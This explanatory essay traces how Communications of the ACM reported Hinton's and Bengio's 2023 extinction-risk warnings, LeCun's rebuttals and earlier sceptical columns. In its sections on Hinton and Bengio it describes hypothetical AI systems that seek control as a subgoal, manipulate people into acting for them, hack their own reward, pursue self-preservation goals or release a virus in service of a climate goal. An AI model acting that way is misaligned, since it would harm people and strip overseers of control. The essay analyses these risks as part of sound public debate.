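# How Communications of the ACM covered Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's warnings about AI risk

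## What did the three laureates say in 2023, and what kind of publication is Communications of the ACM?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for developing much of deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, image recognition and machine translation. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn that artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction, and LeCun replied publicly that they were wrong. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives the Turing Award, also publishes the magazine Communications of the ACM (CACM), so the magazine's editors and writers were covering a dispute among three people their publisher had honoured.

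### The society, the prize and the magazine

The ACM is a professional society for computing, founded in 1947. People often call its Turing Award the Nobel Prize of computing, as MacTutor's *Turing Award* notes, and it has carried $1 million since 2014. The 2018 citation, reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits Hinton, LeCun and Bengio with breakthroughs "that have made deep neural networks a critical component of computing". A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs are right. *Neural Net Worth*, a Communications of the ACM news article about the award, divides the credit roughly as follows. Hinton helped to develop backpropagation, which measures the error at a network's output and passes it backwards so that each connection can be adjusted. LeCun developed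 convolutional networks, which look for the same visual feature throughout an image. Bengio came up with word embeddings, which represent words as patterns of activity so that a network can work with language. The award recognizes their technical achievements and doesn't give them any special standing as forecasters.

CACM goes out each month to more than 100,000 ACM members, according to Communications of the ACM, and its website carries new material every business day. The editors publish online first and consider pieces for print afterwards, so a CACM piece may not have appeared in print. Requirements also vary by type of piece, according to Communications of the ACM's *Author Guidelines*. Opinion pieces go through peer review and then to the editorial board, which asks for careful reasoning, allows five pages and ten references, and welcomes controversy. Professional science writers,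 both staff and freelance, write the news items, which run to 2,000 words at most. BLOG@CACM publishes first-person posts by a group of bloggers that anyone may volunteer to join. The guidelines set no length or reference limits for these posts, and the blog's entry doesn't mention peer review.

A blog post is thus good evidence of what one contributor thinks and what the editors are willing to host, but of little else. Unlike a blog post, an opinion column must convince reviewers that its argument is coherent, though they need not agree with it. Neither represents the ACM's position. Readers may not notice the blog. In an old survey that Communications of the ACM reported, 40% of readers did not know of BLOG@CACM or had no opinion about it.

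### The events of 2023

The dispute grew out of the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, it called for governments to impose a moratorium. The signatories wanted the pause used to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded.

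Hinton did not sign the letter, as Fortune (2023) noted when he left Google at the start of May. He told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly while he worked there, so the missing signature is weak evidence of how worried he was. But he did reject a pause. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, quotes him calling it "utterly unrealistic", since China would carry on if the United States stopped. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety.

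On 22 May, Bengio (2023) published a long post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. Eight days later, he and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Leaders from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, did not.

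At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June, Bengio and LeCun debated whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The physicist Max Tegmark spoke on Bengio's side and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell on LeCun's. Two days later, Bengio (2023) published answers to 22 sceptical questions in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*.

In late October the argument moved to social media, after Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some AI risks to bring on regulation and shut out competitors. Hinton objected that he had left Google so that he could speak freely. In a post that VentureBeat reproduced, LeCun wrote that he would not call it lying, because some technology leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk", but that he thought they were wrong and exaggerating the risk. The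 week before, Hinton and Bengio had joined 22 other academics and experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

### Hinton: digital minds can share what they learn

Four years earlier, the three had expressed similar views. In a joint interview with Communications of the ACM about the award, Bengio said on behalf of all three that "we are far from human-level AI", and neither of the others objected.

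Hinton had long assumed that brains were better than computer models. He told RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that in early 2023, while trying to make AI use less energy, he realised that digital computers "might actually be superior to biological intelligence". His reason was that digital knowledge can be copied. A digital network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and any suitable machine can load them. In a 2022 paper quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), Hinton had called such knowledge "immortal" because it survives the hardware. Learning that depends on the quirks of one physical device, as a brain's does, is lost when that device stops working.

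Identical copies of a model can also pool their experience by each studying different material and then merging the changes to their weights. In remarks to the BBC that Fortune (2023) reported, Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know a thing as soon as one of them has learned it. Bengio took up the argument, saying that machines can exchange trillions of parameters, while people pass on a few bits per second through language.

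Hinton had another, weaker reason. He told a conference that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person, Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He suspected that their learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. But models are trained on far more text than a person could read, and a brain also uses its connections for seeing, moving and much else that a count of facts leaves out.

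This makes a machine dangerous only if it also pursues goals. Hinton expected that someone would eventually let AI systems set their own subgoals, which are intermediate steps toward completing a task. More control over one's surroundings helps with almost any task, so a capable system would tend to seek control whatever its original instructions were. Keeping it away from machinery would not help much, because it could persuade people to act for it, having learned manipulation from "all the novels that ever were and everything Machiavelli ever wrote". He told CNN that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

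That last point is an observation about the past, and Hinton did not present it as proof. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* reports an interview in which he said people might manage to keep smarter machines benevolent, "but maybe not."

### Bengio: how a machine could go rogue, and how to price the risk

Bengio's views changed more during the year than the list of signatures suggests. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained his support for the pause letter but wrote that it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He worried then about people misusing such tools, through malice or ignorance. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", arguing that distant risks are uncertain while present suffering is not.

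By late May, Bengio had written out an argument that AI systems themselves could become dangerous. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He assumes that computers can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines, and that a computer able to learn as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could be copied and would have more memory and bandwidth. Engineers already train systems to pursue goals by rewarding them for success. He concludes that someone could build a superintelligent system with its own goals, and that it would be potentially rogue if those goals did not firmly include human welfare.

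The conclusion is only that such a system *could* exist. Bengio concedes this, and he describes several ways in which it might actually come about:

- Someone who wants mass death builds it on purpose. Once the recipe is public and the hardware cheap, a single person is enough, whereas a nuclear weapon takes scarce material and a large organisation.
- Nobody intends any harm, but the system pursues a reasonable goal by a terrible route. Bengio's example is an AI that people ask to fix climate change and that designs a virus to reduce the human population. Companies and armies under pressure from rivals have reason to grant such systems more autonomy.
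- The system learns to cheat on its own reward, as an animal with an electrode in its brain will press the pleasure lever until it starves. Keeping the reward flowing then matters more to it than any rule its designers added.

How likely is all this? In his FAQ Bengio declined to give one number and offered a way of working it out. He asks readers for four probabilities, all on the assumption that society and regulation stay as they are. *A* is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. *B* is that, given *A*, someone will deliberately instruct one to do something catastrophic. *C* is that, given *A*, someone will make one that is autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is that existing defences will nevertheless protect us. The risk is then approximately

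*P*(A) × [1 − (1 − *P*(B)) × (1 − *P*(C))] × (1 − *P*(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, if the two are independent. For illustration, if a reader gives *A* 50%, *B* 10%, *C* 20% and *D* 90%, the middle term is 28% and the whole product is 1.4%. This reader thinks each kind of misuse is unlikely and our defences are very good, but still gets about a 1-in-70 chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, the expected loss would be more than 100 million lives.

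This is why Bengio thinks a small probability is no reason to relax, since the size of the harm matters too. He answers the objection that extinction scenarios are too uncertain to count by saying that uncertain doesn't mean unlikely. If a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, he thinks the sensible response is to investigate them. He also acknowledged his own uncertainty, giving a 95% range of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman AI, down from 20 to 100 before ChatGPT and GPT-4.

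The formula's result depends on the estimates one puts into it, so it cannot settle the matter. Someone who thinks *A* has almost no chance of happening within ten years will get a risk close to zero, which was roughly LeCun's position.

### LeCun: wrong kind of machine, wrong kind of motive

LeCun told CACM in 2019 that the smartest AI systems had "less common sense than a house cat" and that scaling up current methods alone would not be enough. *Deep Learning for AI*, a CACM article he wrote with Bengio and Hinton, gives the technical grounds for this view. They note that people and animals pick up enormous background knowledge by watching the world, which is why a person can learn to drive in a few hours. Training a network to fill in a missing word works well because the candidates form a finite list. Predicting how a video will continue is far harder, and they called it essentially unsolved.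 In 2023 LeCun concluded that systems trained mainly on text had little grasp of the physical world and could not properly plan in it, however fluent they sounded.

In his October post he accused the worried technology leaders of expecting superhuman AI very soon and assuming that it would share every trait of existing language models. He rejected both beliefs. If the machines that eventually match people have a different design, the faults of today's chatbots are a poor guide to how dangerous those machines will be.

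LeCun's case against a takeover does not depend on his being right about timing. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had argued in *Scientific American* that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence. Machines did not evolve by fighting for survival, they argued, so they will not want power unless somebody builds that wish into them. LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that fear of a takeover projects human nature onto machines. He expected engineers to make advanced AI safe as they had made jet engines safe, by working on it once it existed. He proposed systems that can act only to satisfy objectives their designers set, including guardrails.

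This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an intelligent machine must be ambitious. It is weaker against Hinton and Bengio, who argue that a machine would seek control because control is useful, even if it had no instinct for it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the guardrails. Bengio objects to these on the basis of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracked what we wanted stops tracking it once a powerful system optimises for the measure. In his FAQ, he also answers the retort "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" by pointing out that people are sometimes greedy, malicious or mistaken. In 1945, physicists went ahead with the first atomic bomb test despite uncertainty about whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

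They also disagreed about who should have the technology. LeCun saw a "superiority complex" in leaders who trusted themselves, but not the public, with powerful AI, and praised Meta for releasing its models openly. Bengio wanted to restrict access to superhuman systems until someone could show they were safe, and quoted Hinton's question about how people would feel about open-source nuclear weapons.

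Bengio nonetheless thought people overstated the split, at least when they set concern about present harms against concern about catastrophe. He argued that audits, oversight and regulation help with both, and that the droughts climate change is already causing are no reason to ignore future sea-level rise. He also accepted the sceptics' main technical point, that AI still lacked fundamental pieces. He and LeCun were closer on that point than the headlines implied, but they disagreed about how soon researchers might find those pieces and how much to do before anyone knew.

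None of the three has since changed sides. In October 2025 Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that building machines much smarter than us with "their own preservation goals" would be like creating a competitor to humanity (Fortune, 2025). At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he described his work on an AI system with no hidden agenda (Pomeroy and Whiting, 2026). That work develops his 2023 idea of a machine that answers questions but has no goals. He and Hinton signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In August 2025 Hinton suggested that developers try to give AI something like a mother's concern for people, since he did not expect people to keep smarter systems submissive. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found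 a company that builds "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He still considered them a better route to intelligence than larger language models.

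## What had the magazine published about AI as a threat to humanity before 2023?

Writers in CACM's opinion pages had been arguing about AI as a threat to humanity for about eight years before Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings. A burst of publicity started the argument. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that become far more intelligent than people and escape human control. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which called for research on making AI do what people want and did not mention extinction. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed it, as did Moshe Vardi, then CACM's editor-in-chief. Most of the CACM writers who discussed the threat were sceptical, some much more than others.

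### Dietterich and Horvitz: study it, but fix the nearer problems first

Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) were the mildest of the sceptics. Their three-page piece, *Rise of Concerns about AI*, appeared in the October issue. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. Eric Horvitz, a former AAAI president, ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. Both had signed the January letter.

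Dietterich and Horvitz observed that the prominent people who feared for humanity's survival came "mostly from outside of computer science". Many of those people had in mind an "intelligence explosion", an idea that goes back to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good. In this scenario, someone asks an AI system to design a better version of itself, and that version designs a still better one, in a runaway process. Dietterich and Horvitz replied in one sentence that the idea conflicts with what computer scientists know about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They admitted that nobody had formally studied the possibility in any depth, and conceded that systems that redesign themselves might still make "significant jumps in competencies".

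They also pointed out that a machine doesn't have to be brilliant to be dangerous. A program that controls large weapons systems, a big share of the financial markets or equipment for synthesising biological molecules could do great harm if nobody supervised it closely.

Most of the article concerns five nearer risks. The first is bugs. Engineers find it hard to guarantee that a program that has learned from data will behave properly in a situation nobody foresaw. The second is cyberattacks, including tampering with the data a system learns from. The third is the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem. The fourth is shared autonomy, where people and machines hand control back and forth. The article cites airline accidents in which pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding what the aircraft was doing. The fifth is the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

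Dietterich and Horvitz imagine a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 mph. It follows the instruction, but the instruction left out everything the passenger took for granted. The car is like the broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants it to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. To prevent such failures, Dietterich and Horvitz propose systems that work out what people mean, ask when they are unsure and always accept correction. They add that many stories of runaway superintelligence involve the same problem. Bengio's climate-change example from 2023 is one of these stories.

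They also wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judge the risk to be very small and far in the future. They wanted more in-depth study of how people might lose control of AI systems, even temporarily, and safety practices if that study found a significant risk. Their position fell far short of the 2023 extinction statement, but they were far from telling people to stop worrying.

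### What can computational complexity rule out?

Complexity theory studies how quickly the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets bigger. For some problems, they grow very fast. Suppose that each extra item doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster can then handle only about ten more items in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If designing a better AI is a problem of this kind, a machine that has made itself a thousand times more powerful has gained very little for the next round of improvement, and the explosion dies out.

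Toby Walsh, an AI professor who had also signed the 2015 letter, spelled the argument out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Even exponential improvement cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially, and no improvement will solve undecidable problems, for which no general algorithm exists. But Walsh conceded that much of the theory is about the worst case. AI programs mostly use heuristics, shortcuts that usually work, on problems that would be hopeless to solve exactly every time. He still maintained that heuristics have limits too, so even a superhuman machine will be unable to solve some classes of problem.

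That claim may well be true, but its implications are limited. Roman Yampolskiy replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that superintelligence doesn't require solving undecidable problems, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. The blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar point about NP-hard problems, for which most theorists expect no fast general method. Such results apply to methods that must handle every possible case, which practical work seldom requires. Gwern adds in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate return. No computer can play chess perfectly, for example, but computers play well enough to beat the best human players.

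A human brain cannot solve intractable problems either, so the theory gives no reason to think that the limit on intelligence is anywhere near the human level. It rules out a machine of unlimited ability, but not one that plans, persuades and writes software better than any person. Such a machine would be enough to pose the dangers that Hinton and Bengio described in 2023.

The argument is stronger as a claim about speed. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall asked how strongly a system's intelligence resists further improvement, a quantity Bostrom calls recalcitrance. Benthall concluded that a system could not set off an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own algorithms, and that the rising cost of hardware and data could hold back the other routes. He described this as suggestive, not decisive. Good's scenario is frightening largely because of its speed. If Benthall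 is right, people would have more time to notice trouble and respond, though a slower rise could still lead to the same outcome.

The dispute has continued. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, still argues from complexity theory against the idea of a uniquely dangerous superintelligence. But *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) also lists several other objections to an intelligence explosion, including doubts about whether growth would accelerate and the difficulty of evaluating each supposed improvement.

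### Dubhashi and Lappin: a mere logical possibility

CACM published a much more hostile view of the idea in its February 2017 issue. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) argued in *AI Dangers* that the case for a singularity fails. Devdatt Dubhashi is a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology, and Shalom Lappin worked on philosophy and linguistics at the University of Gothenburg.

They began with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates from Moore's Law, the exponential growth in the power of computer chips. They objected that the law describes hardware, which will eventually reach physical limits, and that faster chips do not by themselves produce better ideas about intelligence. They wrote that progress in AI comes in irregular spurts.

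Next they turned to deep learning, the strongest evidence for rapid progress at the time. They gave three reasons for not projecting it forward to superintelligence:

- Nearly all the successes used supervised learning, in which people label large numbers of examples, although most of the world's data has no labels.
- The systems performed narrow tasks such as recognising images, and did not reason about complicated matters.
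- None of the algorithms improved itself in the loop that Good had imagined.

In 2017 the sceptics cited in support a 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award. The three had written that they expected major progress to come from combining what neural networks learn with complex reasoning.

This was a fair description of the technology in 2017, but it did not hold as a forecast. By July 2021, when the magazine published the Turing Lecture by Bengio and his colleagues, training models to predict missing words had removed much of the first reason, because such training needs no labels. General-purpose language models later weakened the second reason.

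Dubhashi and Lappin called the argument in Bostrom's book and in *Here Be Dragons*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, "more subtle" than Kurzweil's. In this argument, a machine's only goal is to make paper clips. As the machine improves, it adopts intermediate goals that help it make them, and one of these might be to use up every available resource, including people. Hinton made essentially this argument about subgoals in 2023. Dubhashi and Lappin complained that both books ignored the actual state of AI. That is an objection to the books' relevance in 2017, and they did not identify a false step in the argument itself.

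Their main conclusion was that the case for existential risk "seems to rest on mere logical possibility". They argued that many disasters are logically possible, and that before responding to one we need a good estimate of the risk and a good understanding of what would cause it. In their view, climate change and gene editing meet this standard but superintelligence does not. They called the probability of a singularity "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and said most leading AI researchers agreed.

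This is the weakest part of the article. If AI is too immature for a credible risk assessment, as they also maintained, nobody can credibly call the risk exceedingly small. They cited no survey to support their claim about what leading researchers thought, although they may well have been right in 2017. They did praise the safety work in a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because its concerns were based on real machine-learning research.

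They put the danger of unemployment first. They cited estimates that automation could eliminate up to half of the jobs in Western economies within a few decades, and they expected the owners and designers of the machines to take most of the gains. They doubted that new jobs would replace the old ones, as had happened with earlier technologies, because AI can affect almost every kind of work at once. They hoped that people and machines would work in partnership, but did not think this would be enough, and called for governments to plan for the upheaval.

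### Parnas: do not trust a program you don't understand

In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the software engineer David Parnas (2017) hardly discussed extinction. He mentioned that famous people feared AI would make humans superfluous, but his own concern was that AI methods can produce systems that are "untrustworthy and sometimes dangerous".

Parnas blamed heuristics, because most people ignore a rule of thumb when it leads to something stupid, but a computer follows it anyway. He accepted heuristics for choosing among several acceptable answers, or for speeding up a search that will either find a solution or show that none exists. For everything else, he wanted programs that can be shown to be correct in any situation that might arise.

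His evidence was mostly anecdotes from the 1960s. As an examiner for a 1967 doctoral thesis, he asked to try a program that supposedly understood drawings and typed questions about them, and he kept finding inputs that made it fail. The supervisor, the Turing Award winner Herbert Simon, replied that the system was not designed for "antagonistic users". Around 1964 a fellow student, Robert Dupchak, built a small box that consistently beat people at a coin-guessing game. It stored its opponent's past moves and played as if the patterns would repeat. The people it beat thought it must be very intelligent, but anyone who knew how it worked could beat it.

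Parnas was wrong about where the technology was going. He wrote that neural networks could perform simple tasks and that conventional programs were generally more efficient. Less than two years later, the ACM gave its highest award for work on neural networks. His main point has held up better. He argued that we cannot trust a device unless we know how it works, and that programs that almost always work are dangerous because people come to depend on them. Nobody can tell what a neural network will do by inspecting its billions of connection strengths, so anyone who accepts Parnas's standard has a reason to worry about powerful networks, whatever they think about superintelligence.

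Parnas himself did not draw that conclusion. In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, a later page of readers' letters, he confirmed that he did not share the fear of humans becoming superfluous. Uri Kartoun, a reader, had suggested an equation for AI risk, modelled on the one astronomers use to estimate how many alien civilisations might be able to contact us. Parnas answered that no formula could be reliable without a definition of AI. Bengio's 2023 formula was roughly this kind of equation. It partly avoids Parnas's objection because it assigns probabilities to events. However, one of those events is the arrival of "superhuman AI", and people can argue about what that means.

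### Does a danger now count against a danger later?

All three articles directed readers to more immediate problems, and two other CACM contributors said outright that worrying about superintelligence was a distraction. Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, argued that the real threat comes from machines that are too dumb, but which people trust outside their narrow competence. Jerry Kaplan, in *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, called fears of a takeover "misguided at best". The sceptics disagreed about the more immediate problems. Kaplan expected the economy to replace lost jobs as it always had, whereas Dubhashi and Lappin thought mass unemployment was the main danger.

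Both dangers can be real, so the existence of one is not evidence against the other. The distraction argument also assumes that attention to the distant danger takes attention away from the near one, and neither Bundy nor Kaplan gave evidence for that. Bundy had a better argument about timing. If the best systems of 2017 could play Go but do nothing else, general intelligence was probably some way off. In a letter printed in Communications of the ACM, a reader objected that Bundy had drawn too much from four narrow systems. Bundy replied that people too easily extrapolate from spectacular success in one area. This was reasonable, but it depended on the systems of the day and would weaken as systems became more general.

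Some near dangers make the distant ones more believable. The car that takes its passenger too literally is pursuing the wrong goal, and a more powerful machine with the same fault could do more damage. The example doesn't settle the matter, because a more powerful machine might also be better at working out what the passenger meant. An essay in TIME makes the related point that competition pushing organisations to replace people with poorly tested AI does harm now and would do more as the systems improved.

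Bundy opened by claiming that dumb machines threaten individuals and not humanity. But he conceded that they could threaten everyone if people were foolish enough to give them control of weapons like the missile defence system the Reagan administration proposed in 1983. That system would have had to shoot down Soviet missiles within seconds, leaving no time for a person to intervene. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that a false alarm might cause it to start the nuclear war it was meant to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had already set off existing warning systems.

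### From outsiders' alarm to insiders' alarm

The remark that the alarm came from outside computer science gave readers a reason to doubt it. If physicists and entrepreneurs are frightened of AI while the people who build it are calm, it is natural to suspect that the frightened ones don't understand the technology. Bundy named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. Kaplan blamed public figures outside the field, "and even a few within" it, for encouraging overblown press reports. The contrast was never complete, since AAAI had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008, co-chaired by Horvitz.

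In 2023 the suspicion stopped being plausible, because Hinton and Bengio had helped to invent the methods in question, and Dubhashi and Lappin had cited them as authorities on what those methods could not yet do. The Center for AI Safety also listed Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, as signatories of its *Statement on AI Risk*, which warned of extinction. A third Turing Award winner, the cryptographer Martin Hellman, signed it, and so did Horvitz. He may not have changed his position, since Bengio too thought that even a small risk deserved action, but the statement's phrase "a global priority" is much stronger than the language Horvitz and Dietterich had used in 2015.

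None of this refutes the sceptics' arguments. A limit derived from complexity theory holds or fails regardless of who is worried, and LeCun, who had won the same prize and knew much the same things, thought his colleagues were wrong. But sceptics could no longer dismiss the worriers as outsiders, and it was harder to claim that leading researchers agreed the risk was negligible.

Before 2023, CACM's coverage of the laureates gave regular readers little reason to expect warnings from them about AI as a threat to humanity. In the magazine's joint interview about the award, the social concern Bengio raised was that a few countries and companies might end up with the wealth and know-how. The 2021 Turing Lecture covers the technical future of deep learning and does not discuss loss of control. Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023. The year before, he and LeCun sat on a panel at the Heidelberg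 Laureate Forum, a meeting of prizewinners and young researchers. According to CACM's *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through*, the speakers talked about hate speech, reasoning and the many African languages that AI does not serve. LeCun was the most optimistic of them and remarked that "the progress is accelerating".

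## How did the magazine report the warnings in 2023?

CACM published little about the warnings in 2023, and most of it appeared on its blog. A longtime critic of Hinton's technical views wrote the earliest piece.

### A critic takes Hinton's side

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, had been arguing since at least 2019 that current approaches to AI would not produce systems people could trust. When Hinton left Google at the start of May, Marcus wrote about it in his newsletter, and BLOG@CACM republished the post.

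*Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* starts with Marcus's disagreements with Hinton. Unlike Hinton, Marcus favours AI that manipulates symbols. He also rejects Hinton's view that neural networks understand the world, and Hinton probably thinks AGI is closer than Marcus does.

Marcus then discussed three worries Hinton had described to the New York Times. Hinton feared that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until ordinary people could not tell what was true. He also feared that bad actors would misuse AI, and found it hard to see how to prevent them. Finally, he worried that future systems might threaten humanity because they pick up unexpected behaviour from their data. Marcus agreed "with every word", and said he had made all three points in a TED talk less than two weeks earlier.

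Marcus proposed an International Agency for AI, as he had in that talk and in an article he co-wrote for The Economist. The agency would be global, neutral and non-profit, with guidance from governments, large technology companies, universities and non-profit groups. It would look for technical and political ways to keep AI safe and peaceful. Marcus thought Hinton had independently reached "a very similar place", because Hinton had said the best hope was for leading scientists to collaborate on controlling the technology. This reading is generous, since the remark Marcus quotes does not mention governments, companies or a new institution. Marcus also used the post to ask philanthropists for help.

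Marcus and Hinton wanted more control over AI for different reasons. Marcus mainly feared that people would misuse machines or rely on ones that don't work properly, while Hinton feared that machines would become more capable than people. When Hinton later said on *60 Minutes* that AI systems understand and are intelligent, Marcus replied that they cannot reliably reason about things they haven't met before. Downes, in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, objected that this reply changes the question, since his cat understands a lot without reasoning very well.

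The post also makes Marcus sound closer to Hinton on extinction than he was. In June he told the news agency AFP that he was not that concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He had signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement. He could imagine a catastrophe in which someone used AI to manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blamed Russia, and the quarrel escalated into nuclear war.

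CACM's readers saw Hinton's fear for humanity in two short quotations in a post about a broader set of problems. The only reason the post gave for his fear was that AI systems pick up unexpected behaviour from their data. It left out his argument that digital minds can pool what they learn. A few days later, Marcus published Hinton's reply to him in *AI risks, short-term and long*, and concluded that he and Hinton still differed on technical details but agreed that the risk was serious. That piece is not on the list of Marcus's posts at Communications of the ACM.

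### Why did people sign the pause letter?

Marcus signed the pause letter despite reservations about its details, and many other signatories had reservations too. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec studied the signatories' motives for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in spring 2023. They published a summary on BLOG@CACM and a much longer version elsewhere.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, since an email from MIT students would at least reach those inboxes. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories, while others filled in questionnaires. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All of them read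 and approved the paper's presentation of their views, which makes misquotation unlikely, but they could also have softened what they had said.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some did not think a pause was the right step. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong. Moshe Vardi, CACM's former editor-in-chief, "disagreed with almost every line". One signatory had not read the whole letter.

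They signed because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to it. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down without looking weak to their rivals. Others wanted to reach regulators, or a public they thought misunderstood AI. Vardi valued the letter as a first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The summary on BLOG@CACM does not name the interviewees or mention that one of them had edited the magazine.

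The signatories were all afraid because companies were releasing systems nobody fully understood. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who later shared the 2024 Turing Award, described the same problem as in the example of the car that takes its passenger too literally. An engineer sets an objective, but nobody knows beforehand how the system will meet it. Barto complained that AI developers ignored ordinary engineering practice, in which a civil engineer who invents a new kind of bridge does not just build one and let the public try it.

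Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs. They also talked about convincing falsehoods, political manipulation, people growing attached to chatbots, and a few companies gaining more power than most governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the badly paid workers who screen traumatic material for technology companies without psychological support. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, expected criminals to clone people's voices for fake kidnapping calls. He also feared that someone might use AI to make toxic agents that could kill large numbers of people. This falls short of extinction, but it is close to the misuse Bengio was worrying about that spring.

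None of the signatories wanted to leave AI entirely to the market, but they disagreed widely about what to do instead:

- Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop. He wanted outsiders to be able to examine the data and methods behind each new model.
- Rosman wanted oversight committees and less public access to the largest models, and thought it might still be possible to cap model size in some domains.
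- Barto wanted strong rules for industry that would leave research alone, though he admitted this was hard to arrange.
- Vardi, the MIT researcher Phillip Isola and one anonymous signatory raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.
- James Koppel, a software researcher and one of the few whose main worry was existential risk, thought nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. Even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too much for him.

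Koppel's threshold is slightly below the 1.4% that Bengio's formula gives with the illustrative figures, so a person can think disaster very unlikely and still want to stop.

Several interviewees also wanted to change how universities teach computing. Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, suggested that even technical schools should require some philosophy, because people who work hard at gaining power don't stop to think about what to do with it.

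### What can 37 volunteers show?

Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias", but their sample is good enough for one of their conclusions, that signing the letter did not always mean agreeing with it. A few signatories who rejected its reasoning are enough to prove that. Nobody should therefore have treated the letter's 50,000 signatures as 50,000 votes for the view that AI might destroy humanity.

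The study cannot show how common each view was. Suppose 30 of the 37 contributors were worried mainly about something other than extinction. Their view's share among everyone contacted could then be anywhere from 21%, if all 106 people who did not contribute were worried mainly about extinction, to 95%, if none were. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone cannot narrow the range. People with mixed feelings may have been more eager to explain themselves than people who agreed with every line, or the most frightened may have been the most eager to talk. The contributors were also early signatories, many of whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally, so they may have differed from the tens of thousands who signed later.

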